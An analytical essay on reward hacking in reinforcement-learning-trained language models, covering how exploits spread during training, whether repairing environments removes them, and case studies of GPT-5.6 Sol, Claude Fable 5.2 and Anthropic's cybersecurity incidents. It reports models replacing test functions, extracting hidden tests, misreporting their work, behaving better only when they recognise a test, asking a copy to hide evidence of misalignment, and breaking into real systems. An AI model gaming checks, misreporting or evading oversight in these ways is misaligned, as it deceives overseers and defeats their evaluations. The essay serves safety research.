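Exploits that are somewhat more common can spread during training. In Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a one-billion-parameter Llama model wrote stories about an ancient forest and was rewarded for including a particular word, without being told about it. "Midnight" was in 1.56 per cent of its stories at the start and in half of them after 18 steps. "Copper" started at 0.31 per cent and took 45 steps to reach half. "Tuesday" started at 0.16 per cent and was in 48 per cent of the stories when the run ended at step 100.

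Prime Intellect's conclusion that there is "no rarity floor" for exploits, and that rare ones just take longer to become common, goes further than its evidence. All the published starting frequencies are multiples of 0.16 per cent, or about one story in 640, so the figure for "Tuesday" may come from a single story. The experiment tested nothing as rare as the non-answers to the mathematics problems. Prime Intellect also used a learning rate, which sets the size of each update, 100 times higher than Lyu and colleagues did, so each reward probably changed its model more. The frequency an exploit needs to become common probably varies between training runs.

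### Larger advantages on hard tasks

An attempt that cheats successfully has a larger effect on the model if the other attempts in its group fail. With pass-or-fail rewards, an attempt's advantage in DeepSeek's formula depends only on whether it passes and on the share of its group that passes. If that share is q, the group's mean reward is q and the standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)), so each passing attempt has the following advantage:

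(1 − q) ÷ √(q(1 − q)) = √((1 − q) ÷ q)

For a group of 16 attempts, this gives:

| Attempts that pass | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 12 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 16 | 0 | No failures |

A cheat that is the only success among 16 attempts has an advantage of about 3.9. Its advantage falls to 1 if seven honest attempts also pass, and to 0 if all the others pass. Much of this difference comes from dividing by the standard deviation. Without that step, the advantage would be 0.94 when only the cheat passes and 0.5 when seven honest attempts also pass.

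A lone honest success also has an advantage of 3.9, so hard tasks speed up the learning of any behavior that passes. Hard tasks favor cheating because honest successes become rarer as tasks get harder, while many exploits work equally well on any task. Replacing the test function, for example, takes no more skill on a hard problem than on an easy one.

Lyu and colleagues tested this with two sets of problems. Before training, the model solved the hard problems in one or two of eight tries and the easy ones in five to seven. They also finetuned the model on examples that included some non-answers, because it produced them too rarely on its own. The model then learned to exploit the judge in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none of 12 runs on easy ones. Early in training, the advantage of an accepted non-answer was about 2.6 times as large on the hard problems as on the easy ones. The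 two sets came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not be the only reason for the difference in results.

Prime Intellect also varied the difficulty of a task in which the model had to follow rules on matters such as commas and sentence length. Using the word "silver" secretly earned extra reward. When the model got credit for the rules only if it followed all of them, it almost never succeeded, and "silver" appeared in half of its responses after 38 steps. When it got partial credit for each of seven rules, it could improve gradually, and "silver" took 77 steps to reach half of its responses.

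Here, a very easy task also made the exploit spread faster. When the model had to follow only one rule, which it always did, "silver" took 47 steps to spread. The hidden reward was added to the task reward, so once every response earned the full task reward, only "silver" could raise the score. With a pass-or-fail grader, cheating on an easy task earns no more than solving it. Easy tasks therefore protect well against exploits that replace honest work, but not against those that earn a bonus, such as flattering a judge.

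To discourage the model from using "silver", Prime Intellect told it to avoid the letter "v". Many other words also contain "v", so the visible task became harder, its reward stopped rising, and the model used "silver" more.

### Predicting the first exploit

If a model must be rewarded repeatedly to learn an exploit, it should be possible to predict which exploit it will learn first. Lyu and colleagues calculated the "exposure" of a particular non-answer by multiplying the number of attempts per step by how often the model gives that non-answer and how often the judge accepts it. For example, if the model makes 256 attempts per step, gives the non-answer in 2 per cent of them, and the judge accepts it 60 per cent of the time, the exposure is about three rewards per step.

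In all 12 main runs where the model learned to exploit the judge, it first learned the non-answer with the highest exposure. The non-answer that the judge accepted most often came first in six of those runs, and the one that the model gave most often came first in two. Exposure, which combines both rates, therefore predicted the outcome better than either rate alone.

The researchers then ran a stricter test with only two non-answers in the finetuning data. The model gave one more often, and the judge accepted the other more often. The researchers recorded a prediction before each of six runs, and all six were right. The non-answer the model gave more often won in four runs, and the one the judge accepted more often won in the other two.

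The comparison also suggests that developers who choose graders by accuracy can end up with one that is easier to exploit. One judge, a finetuned version of another, was better at telling ordinary right answers from wrong ones, with a balanced accuracy of 97.9 per cent against the original's 93.3. But it accepted a lone opening brace on 63 per cent of problems, compared with 13 per cent for the original. On hard problems, the model learned to exploit the finetuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one.

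Early exposure to an exploit doesn't predict how a run ends. In several runs, the model later switched from one non-answer to another, and in each case the judge accepted the new one more often. Once nearly every attempt in a group uses the first exploit, it no longer earns more than the average, so only a response that the judge accepts more often can become more common. The model's starting habits therefore seem to matter most early in training, and the judge's weaknesses seem to matter more later, as long as the model still occasionally tries the better exploit.

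These results come from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 14 known kinds of non-answer. A larger model could invent exploits that nobody had listed, and no one could calculate their exposure in advance.

### Telling a model about the exploits

Researchers can also make a model more likely to use an exploit by telling it that the exploit exists. Anthropic did this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), using coding environments from its production training. It told models about exploits through synthetic document finetuning or in the prompt, and the models then learned to use them during reinforcement learning. Anthropic reportedly found it very hard to get Claude to discover exploits without such help. Models that learned to cheat also behaved badly in unrelated tests, but this effect appeared only inconsistently in a later reproduction with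 open models.

That reproduction, by the UK AI Security Institute, shows the role of knowledge more clearly because it used several models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) built programming environments open to three exploits. A program could return an object that counts as equal to anything, exit with a success code before the tests finished, or add a conftest.py file that changed the test results.

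The researchers finetuned two Olmo 3 models and two GPT-OSS models on about 70,000 invented documents describing these exploits. When asked general questions about reward hacking, the finetuned models mentioned one of the three exploits 25 to 30 per cent of the time, compared with 0 to 7 per cent before finetuning. But they cheated only very rarely when tested before reinforcement learning with no description of the exploits in the prompt. The original models never cheated in these tests.

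The documents were enough for both Olmo models to learn to cheat during reinforcement learning, and each did so in both of its runs. Neither GPT-OSS model learned to cheat this way. When the prompt described the exploits, all four models learned to use them, although the same prompt told them not to. The GPT-OSS models were therefore capable of using the exploits, but the documents evidently hadn't made them try often enough.

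It isn't clear why the two families differed. The Olmo models started from checkpoints without any assistant training, while OpenAI had already trained the GPT-OSS models extensively. Redwood Research's version of gpt-oss-120b did learn to edit test files in a different set of coding environments, so the model is not generally resistant to learning exploits.

Golechha and colleagues also removed problems that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve in one try. Removing them would have made honest successes rarer for the much weaker Olmo models and so increased the advantage of any cheat that passed. The results may therefore overstate how easily the same models would learn to cheat on an ordinary mix of easy and hard problems.

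The experiment didn't include a run in which the exploits were available to a model that had neither seen the documents nor received hints in the prompt, so it can't show that the documents were necessary. Another experiment suggests that models sometimes don't need such help. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on contest problems with the same three weaknesses, plus an incomplete set of tests, without telling the model about any of them. By the end of training, it was cheating in about 65 per cent of attempts.

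This model specialises in code, so it may already have known how Python compares objects and how test runners load files. Invented documents supply the same kind of knowledge. A coding model may have read about an exploit during pretraining, so a developer can't assume the exploit is safe just because the training prompts don't mention it.

### Twenty-six exploits and two families of models

EleutherAI's coding models were very slow to learn to exploit weak checkers, which may be partly because of the design of its testbed, djinn. The testbed has 26 kinds of exploit, and each problem's checker is vulnerable to one of them. The easiest exploit only requires the model to put a certain string in a comment. In one of the hardest, the checker computes the expected answers from the same inputs that it passes to the model's program, so the program can change those inputs to ones with known answers.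 Every problem description includes a hint, disguised as a log or a specification, from which the model could in principle work out the exploit.

EleutherAI tried many versions of reinforcement learning on the 8-billion and 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3 models, including different training settings and a second attempt with feedback. The gap between the weak and secure checkers' scores grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Even this gap overstates the cheating, because many of the programs that only the weak checker accepted were genuine attempts with bugs.

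Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, had no such difficulty with the same 8-billion-parameter model. After training in an environment where it could rewrite the test function on every problem, the model cheated 75 per cent of the time. One exploit that always works gives a model far more practice than 26 that each work on a small share of problems. Djinn has about 750 problems, so each exploit would have fewer than 30 on average. A model that learns one exploit therefore gains little unless it can apply the general idea to other problems.

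To test whether models could do that, EleutherAI finetuned them on 371 examples of 13 exploits and tested them on the other 13. Here are the approximate rates for two of the models:

| Finetuned model | Asked to look for exploits | Not asked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 35% | 25% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 35% | Below 5% |

Both models could find about the same share of unfamiliar exploits when asked, but only GPT-OSS regularly did so without being asked. This is good evidence that the ability to exploit a flaw and the tendency to try are separate parts of the prior, and that a test of only one would miss a large difference between these models.

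A model's ability still limits which exploits it finds. Qwen 3 4B failed to find many of them, and EleutherAI reported that Llama models were much worse at finding them, even when told to look. Asking such a model to cheat makes little difference.

In a follow-up, EleutherAI tracked how often GPT-OSS 20B used unfamiliar exploits as it was finetuned on others. At the first checkpoint, it used them twice in about 10,000 attempts. Four kinds of exploit, mostly more complicated than the rest, never appeared at the first three checkpoints, in roughly 4,000 attempts at each. By the end of the experiment, the model used these four in 44 per cent of attempts. Training on some exploits can evidently make a model far more likely to use others, so it may later use exploits that at first seem beyond its ability.

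These small probabilities are hard to estimate in advance. EleutherAI tried starting the model's reasoning with text likely to lead to an exploit and then correcting for how improbable that text was. At the early checkpoints, the estimates were between a few hundred and 100,000 times too low. The method was good at predicting which exploits would become common, but the test was easy because it mostly required distinguishing a model trained on exploits from one trained on something else.

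### Retreat and return

A model may also try an exploit, abandon it, and later return to a better version. Wu and Tang observed this in two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B. They chose models from before developers routinely trained against automatic graders, so that such training would not complicate the results. At each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 16 medium and hard LeetCode problems. A program earned 0.5 points for compiling and 3 more for passing the tests. The model could replace the test function, although the prompt never encouraged this.

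In roughly the first ten steps, the models replaced the test function in many attempts, but they used real test cases, which their own programs then failed. From then until about step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems. After that, they again replaced the test function, this time with one that just printed a message such as "All tests passed." The researchers saw the same pattern in five runs of each model.

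Wu and Tang call the first phase failed hacking, but one of the published examples looks like an honest, mistaken attempt to write test cases, as programmers often do for their own code. If many of the early attempts were like this, the models started with an ordinary habit that happened to overwrite the grader, rather than a plan to cheat, and training reinforced the version that always passed.

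The researchers suggest that the middle phase taught the models what sort of output would pass. A simpler explanation is that test functions that check nothing were rare at first and took about 25 steps to spread. The early test functions were common but seldom earned reward, so training discouraged them. This fits the exposure calculation, in which an exploit must be both frequent and effective.

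After training, the researchers tested the models on new problems where they could still replace the test function:

| Model | Could replace the tests in training | Could not |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 99.9% cheating | 2.5% cheating |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.9% cheating | 1.9% cheating |

The models that learned to cheat did so instead of learning to program. When they could no longer replace the tests, they solved only 1.2 and 1.9 per cent of the problems, compared with 15.2 and 6.8 per cent for the models trained without the exploit.

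Wu and Tang then looked at what brought the cheating back. With easy and medium problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never returned to cheating, but Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer of them, did return to it. In a second test, the researchers capped the number of correct solutions that could influence each update, with caps ranging from 50 of the 256 attempts down to 10. Both models turned to cheating sooner when the cap was lower.

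The second test is stronger evidence because it changed only the amount of honest reward and kept the problems, the flaw and the starting model the same.

The model that Beigi and colleagues trained had a longer honest phase. The share of its programs that passed the full tests rose to 49 per cent around step 100, then fell to 12 per cent as the model came to rely on cheating. During the same run, the share that passed the flawed tests rose to 86 per cent, so a developer who looked only at the reward would have seen steady progress.

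In examples that the researchers selected, the model's understanding of one exploit changed during training. At step 40, it returned an object that counts as equal to anything and treated this as a valid solution. By step 80, it was unsure whether this was valid. At step 140, it wrote that the trick did not solve the problem but would still pass the tests.

EleutherAI's follow-up also suggests that early exploits are often accidental. Of 56 exploits at an early checkpoint, 62.5 per cent followed reasoning that contained no words such as "cheat" or "bypass". At a later checkpoint, only 16.7 per cent of 192 exploits did. EleutherAI used finetuning, and a list of words is a crude test of intent, but the trend matches the examples from the reinforcement learning run. An honest model might find its first exploit by mistake and learn only later that it is one. A low initial willingness to cheat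 would then protect against reward hacking less than people who emphasise it might hope.

Throughout training, Beigi and colleagues also asked the model directly about finished programs. It first got better at judging whether a program was correct, then at predicting whether the grader would accept it, and then at explaining how to exploit the difference. All three abilities improved before cheating became frequent. This early learning about the grader is consistent with the view that training teaches models to serve the grader, but it doesn't establish that view, because a model can predict a grader's verdict without wanting to satisfy it, and this model was training against a flawed grader the whole time.

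### The order of tasks

The order of training can change how soon cheating takes over, even with the same tasks and starting model. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 reinforcement learning runs on LeetCode problems with small Qwen 3 models. Most of the settings used the replaceable run_tests() function from the loophole experiment. The researchers recorded the first step at which the model cheated in at least half of its attempts.

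A model that cheated more before training did not always reach that point sooner. Allowing more attempts per problem could make this happen sooner, which fits the idea that the first difficulty is finding the exploit. Training on easy problems before hard ones, a common practice, also led to earlier cheating than many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order concentrates the hard problems late in training, where honest solutions are too rare to compete with an exploit the model has already found.

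They then built a simulator from a few of the runs and used it to choose four new orders for the same problems. In real training, the new orders delayed the takeover by 96.6 per cent on average, compared with four simpler orders. One of the simpler orders put the problems on which the model was most likely to cheat first, which may exaggerate the improvement. Delaying cheating doesn't prevent it, though a developer who stops training before the takeover may get most of the benefit.

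In another environment, the prompt showed a few example tests, and a program that passed only those still earned full reward. At first, most of these programs were simply wrong, and far fewer hardcoded the example answers, but hardcoding eventually became the most common approach. Unlike the unrelated mistakes in Zhang's experiment, hardcoding works on any problem whose tests the model can read.

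### Flaws that later models may find

People who blame the environments can fairly say that none of these exploits would have spread if the grader had rejected them, and that developers choose how hard the tasks are, what order they come in and how many share a flaw. People who emphasise the prior can say that a list of flaws doesn't predict how much a model will cheat, because many flaws have no effect on a model that never tries the exploit.

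The number of rewards an exploit receives depends on its prior probability multiplied by its acceptance rate, so neither factor matters more in general. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, the judges' acceptance rates varied from almost zero to around 90 per cent, while the researchers kept each non-answer between 0.3 and 4 per cent of the finetuning data. It is therefore unsurprising that the acceptance rate was the better predictor. In ordinary training, one exploit may be thousands of times more likely than another, so differences in the prior could matter more.

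The prior also changes as developers build better models. Rajan's stronger attacker got incorrect patches past tests that had stopped a weaker attacker. If a newer model also tries such exploits without being asked, an old flaw can start to affect training even though nobody has changed the environment. Anthropic has written that reducing reward hacking "becomes harder as models advance".

Greater ability can also make a model less likely to learn to cheat. When more of its honest attempts succeed, cheating earns less extra reward by comparison, which is probably why Phi-4-mini stayed honest on the easier problems and Llama-3.2-3B did not. However, developers tend to give better models harder tasks, which removes much of this protection. An environment in which no earlier model cheated therefore needs to be tested again with each new model.

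## What remains after environments are repaired

Developers can close some exploits before training starts by retesting environments with each new model. But sometimes the model finds an exploit first, and by the time anyone closes it, the model has been rewarded thousands of times for using it. Whether the cheating then stops depends partly on how common it has become.

### Training on after a repair

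If a developer repairs a grader in the middle of a training run and continues training, attempts that use the old exploit score zero. If an honest attempt in the same group passes, the failed exploit has a negative advantage, and training makes it less probable. But if every attempt in the group fails, the model learns nothing from that problem, and the exploit remains as probable as before.

With 16 attempts per problem, and a model that solves the problem in 15 per cent of the attempts where it honestly tries, the odds look like this:

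| Share of attempts that use the closed exploit | Groups with at least one honest success |
|---|---|
| 50% | 71% |
| 90% | 21% |
| 99% | 2.4% |
| 99.9% | 0.24% |

Phi-4-mini cheated in 99.9 per cent of attempts after Wu and Tang trained it with a replaceable test function. At that rate, only about one group of attempts in 400 would push the model back towards honest work after the environment was repaired. Each push would be strong because a lone success in a group has a large advantage, so recovery could speed up once it began. But it might take so long to begin that the developer would do better to return to older weights, as Anthropic did when Mythos Preview started writing notes to an imagined reviewer.

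Habits learned by reinforcement learning may also be hard to remove in less extreme cases. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a 2026 paper, describes training models in four deliberately flawed environments. In the first, a model could gain by appearing safe only in situations that looked like tests. The second used an automatic metric that favoured copied text. The third had a score field that the model could change. The fourth relied on the model's assessment of its own answers, so the model could gain by claiming that they were correct.

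The models often learned to exploit these flaws without being told to. In some cases, their ordinary task performance held steady or even improved as the exploit spread, so a developer who watches only for falling performance would miss the cheating. That developer would catch it in Wu and Tang's models, which learned almost no programming once they could cheat.

The exploits carried over to other settings only to a limited extent, so closing an exploit in an environment should remove much of the harm it did. How much exploits carry over probably depends on the model. EleutherAI's finetuned GPT-OSS 20B used about a quarter of the exploits it had never seen, without being asked to look for any.

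Exploits also spread from a capable teacher model to student models finetuned on its outputs, as o4-mini's cheats did in Countdown-Code. In several cases, the habit persisted more in models that had learned it through reinforcement learning than in models that had copied it from a teacher. This may be because reinforcement learning rewards a model's own attempts in many situations, whereas a student imitates a fixed set of answers. Repairing an environment does not remove exploits that a student copied from a teacher trained there before the repair.

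The environment that rewarded safe behaviour only in test-like situations matters most for judging repairs, because that kind of flaw would teach a model to appear fixed when tested.

### GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026

Small experiments can show that a habit is able to outlast its cause, but not whether this happens in the models that companies release.

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with its standard harness, the software through which a model runs commands and sees the results. The test consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. In one task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden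 source code that described the expected answer.

METR uses these tasks to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
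| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work, and METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Excluding the cheating attempts also left no data for several long tasks, which implies that METR had flagged every usable attempt at them as cheating. This is consistent with Thaman's finding that models cheat more when honest work takes longer.

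The flaws here were in METR's tasks, so the result shows that GPT-5.6 Sol would exploit another organization's environment, but it doesn't show where the model learned to do this. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report. METR says the review did not change its conclusions or tone, and the conclusions are not flattering to OpenAI.

METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly. OpenAI had also told METR about internal incidents, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. METR reasoned that if OpenAI could catch and report behaviour like this, it would probably catch something worse. METR added that it might become more worried if a later model showed far fewer faults, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. By the same reasoning, a drop in the hacking rate after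 an environment is repaired could mean that the model is hiding its hacking better.

### Less cheating without a repair

METR also thinks prompt wording affects how often a model cheats. To measure this effect, Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on each of 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts and audited all 1,518 attempts. With the ordinary prompt, models passed 41.5 per cent of tasks on average, but 37.1 per cent of those passes involved cheating, so they solved only 26.1 per cent of tasks legitimately.

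The other two prompts told the models to solve the task legitimately, and the stricter one also listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0 per cent with the ordinary prompt to 8.5 per cent with the strictest, although nobody had repaired any of the tasks. A developer that repaired its environments and also gave its models stricter instructions could easily credit the repairs with an improvement that came from the instructions.

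Under the strictest prompt, eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, but the cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test's infrastructure. This shift is consistent with models pursuing reward by whichever route was left. However, the instructions had singled out web searches for the answer, so some models may have switched to a method that was less clearly forbidden. Four models cheated more when told not to, but with only 23 attempts per model under each prompt, those increases may be due to chance.

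Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable way to check a repair. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the UK AI Security Institute found cheating on cybersecurity tasks in all five frontier models it tested, and that most of them would not admit it when asked.

### Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026

Claude Fable 5.2 comes closer to the case METR said it would find worrying. Anthropic released it months after the April freeze, when the company repaired its production environments, and the model cheats much less than earlier models on some tests.

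peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, describes running the model on an unfinished benchmark from Goodhart Labs. The benchmark contains honeypots, which are environments planted with a tempting way to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 per cent of the time, and Opus 5.5, the next lowest, about 30 per cent. In almost every environment Fable 5.2's rate was close to zero, and two environments accounted for most of its cheating. The gap between the two models may be particular to this benchmark, because on Gray Swan's tracker both score 4.1 per cent.

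At first, peralice thought Anthropic might have solved the simpler forms of reward hacking. When the graders did mark an attempt as cheating, they were right, but Fable 5.2's account of its work made them look mistaken. The model reported slightly different numbers from those in its code, and the differences materially changed what the solution did. Anyone who relied on the model's explanations would have undercounted the cheating.

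peralice then took one honeypot in which the model did cheat and added a line to the start of the prompt: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Here is how often two versions of Fable took the shortcut:

| Model | Without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The line told both models that they were in a test, so a difference in their ability to notice tests can't explain why only Fable 5.2, the newer model, changed its behaviour much. Four days earlier, peralice had published a post arguing that models often keep cheating even when they are obviously in a test.

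The added line also gives the model a clue about what the testers care about, so the fall from 34 to 7 per cent doesn't necessarily mean that Fable 5.2 was trying to deceive anyone. An agent trying to do what the testers want might take the clue as a reason to avoid shortcuts. So might a reward-seeking model that has just learned that its grader looks at behaviour as well as the score. Even so, a developer wants a model that is honest without the clue.

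As a control, peralice tried a task that was not built as a trap, taken from TerminalBench 4.0, a set of practical computing tasks. The task's grader had known flaws, and peralice raised the target score to make it hard for Fable 5.2 to reach. Fable 5.2 cheated by moving an unusual amount of work outside the function that the grader measured and by tuning its program to the evaluation data. Overall, peralice judged that Fable 5.2 lied, overclaimed and exploited weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 did.

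These results rest on little testing. peralice did the work in a couple of days and called it "all very tentative". Testing is expensive, so peralice tested the effect of only one added sentence, in one environment, and used a single task as the control. peralice originally titled the post "Fable 5.2 is Very, Very Paranoid", but changed the title after a comment from another user because they were no longer sure the description was true. This changes the interpretation of the model's behaviour but doesn't affect the measured rates.

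### How much could recognising tests explain?

Anthropic has evidence that its newest models increasingly recognise tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses figures for Claude Mythos 5.2, a close relative of Fable 5.2. An investigator with access to the model's internal signals reviewed each transcript from Anthropic's behavioural audit. A judge model then scored how strongly those signals linked awareness of being tested to something Mythos 5.2 chose to do.

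Mythos 5.2 reached the threshold in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction, and cheema argues that Anthropic should provide one.

A rough calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that Fable 5.2 recognises peralice's honeypot by itself in 43 per cent of attempts and then cheats 7 per cent of the time, as it does when the prompt tells it about the test. For the overall rate to be 34 per cent, its rate x in the remaining attempts would have to satisfy:

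0.43 × 7 + 0.57 × x = 34

This gives x ≈ 54 per cent, almost exactly the rate at which Fable 5.1 cheats in the same environment. On these assumptions, Fable 5.2 would be no more honest than Fable 5.1 when it didn't notice the test. The close match is partly luck, because the 43 per cent comes from a different model and different tests. If Fable 5.2 never recognised the honeypot without help, its rate of 34 per cent would reflect a real improvement. The published figures are compatible with either explanation.

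Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. In Anthropic's simulations of its cybersecurity incidents, models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated.

### Anthropic's search for a cause

Those simulations were part of an investigation into four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) attributes the models' conduct to recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve a task even when this could cause harm, and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing.

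Biased reasoning was most serious in Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation despite considerable evidence that it was not. When Anthropic showed individual pieces of that evidence to fresh copies of the model, without the task history, the copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic also edited the record of the incident to make the setting look more real, then restarted the model from points within it. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

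Anthropic looked for the origin of this behaviour in its production models and training data, going back to the Claude 4 series. It found examples of biased reasoning in transcripts from reinforcement learning, but these did not become more common over training. It concluded that its environments "do not directly incentivize this behavior" and did not find a definitive root cause.

That inference is sensible, because if biased reasoning had reliably earned reward, training should have made it more common. The result therefore counts against a simple version of the environment explanation, in which Mythos 5 learned to reason this way directly from a flawed grader.

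The model may have had a tendency toward biased reasoning before reinforcement learning, from pretraining or from worked examples written by an earlier Claude model. A stable average rate of biased reasoning could also hide an increase in a few environments and a decrease in others. Biased reasoning is also hard to detect when it is persuasive. New monitors that Anthropic tested, which read a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's argument that the environment was simulated. If Anthropic's search of the training data had the same weakness, it would have undercounted the most convincing cases.

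The finding also concerns only biased reasoning, while impossible tasks would be expected to teach something closer to recklessness. One of the replications was such a task, with its only solution outside the permitted scope. Anthropic had never tested an exercise like this with mixed signals about whether it was real. In the earliest of the four incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

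Anthropic also found that adding more alignment training environments to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on an evaluation it had kept out of training. Biased reasoning has generally declined across its production models too, and is lowest in Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic thinks the added environments may explain some of this decline. Such training could improve a model's behaviour even while some flaws in its other environments remain.

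The improvement is incomplete. In the replication with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models correctly said that they were in a simulation, so 30 per cent may overstate how often they would do this to a system they believed was real. But Mythos 5 had also said that its environment was simulated when it was not, so a model's claim to be in a simulation offers little reassurance.

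### Remaining flaws, lasting habits and recognised tests

When cheating continues after environments are repaired, the most ordinary explanation is that some flaws remain. Anthropic wrote in September that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that encourage misconduct, so it evidently did not think the April freeze had dealt with them all. The cheating that remains in Fable 5.2 fits this explanation well. Anthropic's training monitor had trouble with the subtler exploits, and if its reviewers missed them too, the model would be expected to avoid obvious traps but still game weak graders and misreport its work.

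A lasting habit could produce much the same pattern. A model may have become reward-seeking early in training and stayed that way after the repairs, or it may have picked up the habit from an older model's outputs. The persistence experiments make this plausible. But the habits must be at least partly changeable, since alignment training reduced biased reasoning and one added sentence nearly eliminated Fable 5.2's cheating in a honeypot.

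Better recognition of tests explains that last result more directly than either of the other explanations, and it probably accounts for some of Fable 5.2's low score on honeypots. It explains the cheating on the TerminalBench task only in the sense that the task looked less like a trap. For now, the most likely account is that Fable 5.2 cheats less on obvious tests because it recognises them, and still exploits weak graders elsewhere because of unrepaired flaws or an old habit. The evidence doesn't strongly favour either the flaws or the habit as the cause.

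Researchers could measure the effect of test recognition by giving a model the same exploit in two settings, an obvious honeypot and a close copy of ordinary work. Equal rates of cheating in both would suggest that the model's honesty doesn't depend on recognising the test. A developer could also suppress the internal signals of test awareness in a copy of the model. If cheating in honeypots then rose from 10 per cent towards 30, much of the apparent progress since Opus 5.5 would have come from models recognising tests. Records of real use would also help if reviewers compared the model's actions with its account of them.

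To search for remaining flaws, Anthropic would need to apply the method it used for biased reasoning to the cheating that Fable 5.2 still does. It could count how often models misreport their results in each training environment and see where the rate rises. If removing those environments from a new run lowered the rate in later tests, the likely source would be flaws that the repairs had missed. If the rate never rose in any environment, the misreporting probably came from somewhere else.

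Researchers could test for a lasting habit by comparing two copies of a model. They would let the first copy learn to exploit a flaw, fix the flaw, and continue training until the copy stopped trying the exploit. The second copy would train for just as long in environments that never had the flaw. Both would then get a task that looked like normal work but contained an unfamiliar flaw. If the first copy cheated more, the repair would not have removed all the effects of its earlier training.

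Most of this needs access that outside testers rarely have. METR wrote in June that the usual pre-release testing cannot rule out that a model has learned to evade monitoring, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's systems. Anthropic has since agreed to let METR investigate its four incidents. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the incident period and allows employees to share confidential information. It initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended.

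## Why closing an exploit cannot separate reward from disposition

When researchers closed the run_tests() loophole before training, Qwen3-4B later cheated in about 0 per cent of attempts instead of about 79 per cent. The experiment changed only the incentives. Every copy of the model started from the same weights, so the comparison could not have detected an effect of the model's prior, however large. It therefore cannot show that incentives matter more than the prior.

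When a developer repairs an environment and then measures cheating in it, the repair has removed both the reward for cheating and the chance to see whether the model would cheat.

### Models with nothing to exploit

Suppose three models work in an environment with no exploits. One has learned several ways to cheat but would not use them, another would cheat as soon as it could, and the third has never encountered the idea of cheating. All three have a hacking rate of zero, so the rate cannot distinguish them.

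Khalifa and colleagues avoided a version of this problem on ordinary programming exercises by leaving out programs that failed the visible tests. Otherwise, a model that failed all the tests would have scored zero without showing any resistance to cheating.

Attempts to use a closed exploit can still provide some information about a model's disposition. For example, several models edited SWE-bench's test files even though the grader restores them. But a model that doesn't try may be honest, or it may have realised that the attempt would fail.

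A better test gives the model an exploit that it did not meet in training. Khalifa and colleagues came close to this. Their models had learned to tamper with an arithmetic puzzle's files, and on the programming exercises some hardcoded the visible answers instead. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's hacking rate on HumanEval rose from 4 per cent before this training to 41 per cent after it. Qwen3-8B's rate was still 3 per cent after learning from the worked examples, and reached 17 per cent only after reinforcement learning. Rates were lower on harder LeetCode problems, where the highest was 14 per cent.

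These models had all trained with the puzzle's exploit available. Khalifa and colleagues give no HumanEval rate for the model they finetuned without the cheats, which did not cheat on the puzzle. We therefore don't know whether it would also have avoided using a different exploit.

A model that rarely uses a fresh exploit may still have been rewarded for cheating during training. In another version of the experiment, the researchers told two models about the loophole in the training prompt, and the models exploited it in nearly every attempt. When the researchers removed that part of the prompt for the test, the models almost stopped cheating, although the loophole was still there.

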